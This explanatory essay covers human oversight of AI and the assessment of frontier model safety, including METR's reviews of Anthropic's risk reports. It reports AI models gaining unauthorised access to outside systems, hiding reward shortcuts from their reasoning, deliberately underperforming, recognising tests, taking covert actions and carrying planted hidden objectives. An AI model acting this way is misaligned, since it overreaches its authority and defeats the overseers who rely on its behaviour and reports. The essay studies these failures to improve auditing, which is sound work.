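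Public software projects show a larger difference in review between AI-written and other code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI had no outside review or comment. Many public projects may have nobody available to review, but Duma and colleagues found that, even within the same projects, human-written changes were more likely to be reviewed by humans alone. The gap is smaller at organisations that develop AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 of them and reports that the rate of human review was typically about 8 percentage points lower for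 AI-written changes.

### What reverts can reveal

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, even as human review declined. That is good evidence against a sudden rise in obvious, serious faults, because if AI had written a lot of code that broke the product, developers would have had to remove much of it.

The number of faults can rise even if the share of faulty changes stays the same. If 2% of changes go wrong, doubling the number of changes doubles the faults customers might meet. Reverts per developer at the company increased by an estimated 1.4 times, while all pull requests increased 1.8 times.

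Someone also has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it. If 4% of changes are faulty and developers find and revert half of those, the revert share is 2%. If 5% are faulty but developers find and revert only 40% of those, the share is still 2%. Because fewer people were examining the code, a flat revert share could mean that quality held steady, or that both quality and people's ability to notice faults fell.

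Teams can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to submit a fix in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, but this check left out fixes by other people and faults that took longer to surface. Most of the growth in AI-written code came in the last few months of the study, so slower problems had little time to appear.

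### How soon a mistake comes to light

Programmers get better feedback on code than most professionals get on their work. They can run automated tests within minutes, and a serious fault in a running product may bring complaints the same day. A false answer about history or medicine can go unnoticed indefinitely if it sounds right, because the person who asked may never look it up. Feedback on an AI agent's actions falls between the two. A user will soon notice that a folder has disappeared, but may never learn that a command copied a password to an outside server.

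Even in code, however, faults can go unnoticed. A security flaw may do nothing until an attacker finds it, and code can work correctly while becoming harder to understand or change. Feedback also has to reach the right person. When a product fails, the engineer on duty gets the alert, but the colleague who approved the change months earlier may hear nothing, just as an emergency doctor may not learn what happened to a patient who moved to a ward.

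If feedback determines how well people know their own reliability, code reviewers should be better calibrated than people who rate factual answers, and people who approve commands should fall somewhere in between. Researchers could test this by measuring the calibration of all three groups, but none of the studies described here did so. The studies show that people overlook errors and trust AI systems too much, but not how much they overestimate their own ability to catch errors.

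### Oversight as a legal duty

Human oversight is a common safeguard in plans for using AI, but the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood", according to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, a much stricter standard than whether a person was present. They also warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, because the overseer is responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

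Studies often leave out the people who oversee AI, which is part of the problem. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies relevant to using AI to gather intelligence from public sources. More than 20 named false output as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete system produced it. Few included evaluations by human analysts. The review still recommends that analysts remain responsible for verifying AI output, which makes sense only if they can catch its mistakes.

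Research on people making decisions with AI gives reason to doubt that people can always oversee it well. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Overseers may also have too little time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

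Exam marking is one of the uses that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, along with uses such as screening job applicants. Article 14 of the Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
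- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article also generally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Taken literally, "separately" would rule out a check like the FBI's in the Mayfield case, where the later examiners knew the first one's answer. The law allows exceptions for police and border work. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

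Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like these barely address whether overseers can realistically do what is asked of them at each decision. Overseers who know about automation bias may still be unable to overcome it, just as some of Friedman's officials remained overconfident after reading a warning about overconfidence. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and doesn't require anyone to test them with planted errors.

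The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as exam marking and recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

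## Judging whether a frontier AI model is safe

Before a company deploys a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), its safety researchers estimate how likely the model is to do serious harm. Outside assessors sometimes check the estimate. Both groups look for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Their most important judgement is about a kind of disaster that has not yet happened, so they have no past outcomes to check it against. They often work to the schedule of a company that wants to sell the model.

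In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a 186-page report on the risks its models had posed up to July. The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that claim in October and tentatively agreed, though mostly for less reassuring reasons than a reader might hope.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

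The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic also argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that its tests are very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. If they did miss some, the company thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The other claims cover misalignment that appears only in some situations, misalignment that someone plants deliberately, and whether Anthropic has thought of all the important threats.

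An argument with several layers is most reassuring when the layers fail independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 10% chance that it could act on this unnoticed, and a 10% chance that the safeguards would then fail. If the three are independent, the chance of all of them is one in 1,000. But a misaligned model that recognises tests could spoil both the tests of its aims and the tests of its abilities. If misalignment raises each of the other chances to 50%, the total is

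0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%

That is 25 times higher. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of the argument, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger covert capabilities.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would have prevented one.

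They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The unpublished examples also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These two views are compatible. A doctor can believe that a 20-year-old probably doesn't have bowel cancer, because it is rare at that age, and also think that the scan was too blurred to show it. But age will be less reassuring when the patient is 50, and the argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited weakens much faster. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

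METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the claim, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

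Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also doubted that people could give calibrated answers to such questions. A trial it published in 2025 supports this doubt. In it, 16 experienced programmers expected AI tools to save them 24% of their time on a set of tasks. Afterwards they believed the tools had saved them 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial still shows that programmers can misjudge how much a tool helped with work they have just finished.

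### What ten uneventful releases can show

In March, METR (2026) reviewed the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work, and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR said it was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

An absence of disasters is some evidence of safety, but less than it may feel like. Suppose that a company releases ten models and none causes a catastrophe. If each release carries a risk *r*, the chance of ten uneventful releases is

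(1 − *r*)¹⁰

If the risk per release, *r*, is 26%, the chance of ten uneventful releases is still 5%. By the usual 5% standard, ten uneventful releases therefore rule out only risks above about one in four per release. The company would need about 300 uneventful releases to rule out a risk above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%.

The record is also nearly useless for settling a disagreement between experts. If one assessor puts the risk at 0.1% per release and another puts it at 1%, the probability of ten uneventful releases is 99% on the first estimate and 90% on the second. After ten such releases, someone who began by thinking the two assessors equally likely to be right should favour the first by only 52% to 48%, even though the second puts the risk ten times higher.

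Even this makes the record look stronger than it is, because it treats the releases as repeated trials of the same thing. Each new model can usually do more than the last, so the harmlessness of older models becomes weaker and weaker evidence that a new one is safe.

Smaller failures are much more common than catastrophes and can teach a company more if someone notices them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the test environment wrongly and it was connected to the internet.

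Anthropic found three of the cases when it searched about 141,000 transcripts in July. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, and among them was a fourth case, from January. For about seven months, Anthropic didn't know about a serious failure in its own records.

The company then searched 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those. The search found the same four cases and nothing else as bad. It gave far better evidence than the first search, though Anthropic relied on one of its own models to recognise misbehaviour by others.

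Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests, in this case about chemical and biological weapons. If nobody makes such a request, months without an incident don't show whether the filter works.

### A penalty that taught a model to say less

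Assessors can also get plenty of feedback that misleads them. Frontier models usually write out some reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of misbehaviour, often with the help of other AI models. One common kind is a shortcut, where the model scores well without doing the task as intended.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

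Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked better than it had. Hogarth calls this kind of environment wicked, but this case is harder than his example. His personnel manager sees a distorted sample of applicants, but the applicants don't change in response to what she looks for. Here, training made the model's reasoning less informative, so more training and more careful reading would not have corrected the mistake. Google could discover the mistake only because it could identify shortcuts without relying on the model to mention them.

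Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had produced a similar effect on purpose in 2025. They penalised a model for writing about cheating on programming tasks, and with enough of this training it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Google cites its own accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

### From a few days to four months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some outside testers only days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. METR had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before its release that April.

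Testers usually got the finished model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise during development or internal use. Apollo points to an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The problem arose early in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and stands to gain from more external testing, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

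The arrangements of 2026 are longer and start earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses how four companies used AI agents internally, over a one-month window. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, plans a fuller assessment in 2027.

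In the experiments on time pressure, hurried doctors were usually less confident as well as less accurate. METR's October review fits that pattern, since METR called it lightweight and drew a tentative conclusion. Nobody has measured whether assessors with a few weeks are more overconfident than those with several months. The greater danger may be that readers remember "METR agrees the risk is low" and forget how little material METR had to work with.

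### Who may see the evidence, and who may publish it

An assessor who finds a fault can show a company that it was too confident, but the public learns of the fault only if the assessor is allowed to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, including METR.

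| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports, with the same power of redaction. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
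| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

Anthropic gives METR broader access than OpenAI gives its assessors, though Anthropic's other evaluators see less than METR does. OpenAI works with more organisations, and they examine different things. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz's commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat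 Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

Some of the terms help keep omissions from misleading readers. Transluce will report which access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. Both can tell readers if redactions affected their findings. Transluce will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot.

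Even a power to redact that sounds narrow can remove much of the evidence from a published assessment. In its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and publishing it could have been dangerous, but readers had to take METR's judgement on trust.

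Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody, including the assessors, has a settled method for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, and that companies' claims about it are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. She wants assessors to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell a good investigation from a poor one. Since catastrophes can't supply the feedback, criticism from other experts is one of the few substitutes, though a weaker one because the critics don't know the right answer either.

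Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. METR has called Anthropic's report far from adequate, which is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what it sees. But Anthropic can still dismiss METR, which a bank can't do to its government examiner.

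### Reasons to call a model safe, and reasons to hold it back

A company earns nothing from a model it doesn't release, and its rivals gain if it waits, so we might expect its public statements about safety to be more confident than its private ones.

Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Anthropic also wrote privately that its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But someone reading the public statement would not have guessed how close the estimate was to two, or how unsure the company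 was about it.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

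The company was also too sure of itself after the hacking incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. None of this shows what the writers of these statements privately believed, or that they wrote them to sell models.

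There is also good evidence that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It shelved the model in September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

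Amodei lists costly decisions his company has made, including delaying a model called Mythos and strictly blocking requests that might help someone make a biological weapon. Cotra notes that both companies have also reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Amodei's critics list other decisions, such as dropping Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give adequate assurance that its models were safe.

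The shelved model shows that a failed test can stop a release. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI treats a borderline result, because we don't know which other models a more cautious company would have held back. The decision also came two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when another embarrassing failure would have been unusually damaging. Tetlock and Mellers saw intelligence agencies guard against whichever kind of error they were last blamed for, and AI companies may do the same. If so, their caution could fade after a year without a public failure, even though such a year would not show that the risk had fallen.

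### Planting a fault to see whether anyone finds it

Safety assessors have two advantages that most of the older professions lack. First, they can repeat a test exactly, putting the same question to identical copies of a model as often as the budget allows. A doctor can't send the same patient through the emergency department a thousand times, and nobody can rerun Iraq's weapons purchases under a different government. Second, assessors can plant a fault in a model and see whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it. The Houston laboratory does something similar with its mock cases.

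In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit faults in reward models, which predict what human raters will prefer. They first gave it invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting many of these biases and trained it not to reveal this aim when asked. The model also began to exploit biases that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits.

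Four teams of researchers then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data all identified the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and didn't find the objective.

That result is one of the better arguments for giving outside assessors deep access, but the experiment was very small. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. Only one team worked without the extra access, and it may have failed for some other reason. The teams also knew that the model had a hidden objective, while an auditor of a real model has to decide whether there is anything to find.

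Automated auditors can play the same game many more times. In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that an AI agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. When another agent combined the results of many attempts, the success rate rose to 42%.

In *AuditBench* (2026), Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of tests. They planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret political loyalty, and used different training methods to make four versions of each, for a total of 56 models. None of the models reveals its behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent then investigated the models with various sets of tools. Some tools that gave useful evidence when tested alone did not help the agent reach the right answer, so an auditor can evidently draw poor conclusions even with good tools.

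Auditors sometimes fail even when they know roughly what to look for. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported a game in which one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. One method, a little extra training on a correct answer, consistently restored the underperforming models to their full performance. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so an auditor who relied on it would have wrongly flagged some of them.

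These studies give auditors hard cases with known answers and plenty of failures to learn from, which the FBI's fingerprint examiners lacked. The studies record whether auditors find the fault. If auditors also stated how sure they were before seeing the answer, the same games could measure their calibration with almost no extra work.

### Planted faults may be the easy ones

A good record with planted faults is useful only if real faults are about as hard to find. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. An auditor who finds 75% of planted faults, and never raises a false alarm, examines it and finds nothing. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the chance that the model has one falls to

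0.1 × 0.25 / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) = 2.7%

If the auditor would find only 30% of real faults, it falls to

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 7.2%

The auditor would report the same clean result in both cases, and could honestly cite the same record of success.

Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Researchers plant faults that they have thought of and can describe in a sentence, but a model's ordinary training might produce something vaguer and harder to describe. Planting a fault can also leave traces. Sheshadri and colleagues found that faults they had planted by training models on documents were easier to detect than those they had planted with examples of the behaviour. The difficulty of finding a planted fault therefore depends partly on how it was planted, and no one knows which method produces faults most like those that arise in ordinary training.

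The objection limits what a success can prove, but auditors who miss faults that other people designed for them to find have little reason to be confident of finding faults that nobody designed. Auditors could also practise on real faults that have already come to light, for instance by checking whether their methods would have caught the hacking incidents.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a fingerprint, a model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 exchanges, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in early 2025, and newer models are much more capable.

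A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information it should have passed on. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning showed that it often realised it was being tested, and the researchers found that it took fewer covert actions because of this. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use, though the researchers couldn't say how much.

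A company can greatly underestimate a model's risk if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will take about 1,000 out of 10,000 tests to be real and misbehave in about ten of them. The company will then estimate the rate of misbehaviour at 0.1% rather than 1%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the company more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

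METR raised this concern about Opus 4.6 in March. It thought the model's awareness of tests might have weakened Anthropic's assessment, which had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about. METR inferred that other misbehaviour might have gone undetected, and recommended that Anthropic investigate the problem further.

Assessors can partly avoid this problem by studying what models do in ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise. This is one reason access to a company's internal records matters. At OpenAI, METR plans to search the records of a large training run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed, and Apollo will check whether models have tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. Records of real work have a weakness that tests with planted faults avoid, because nobody knows in advance how many faults the records contain.
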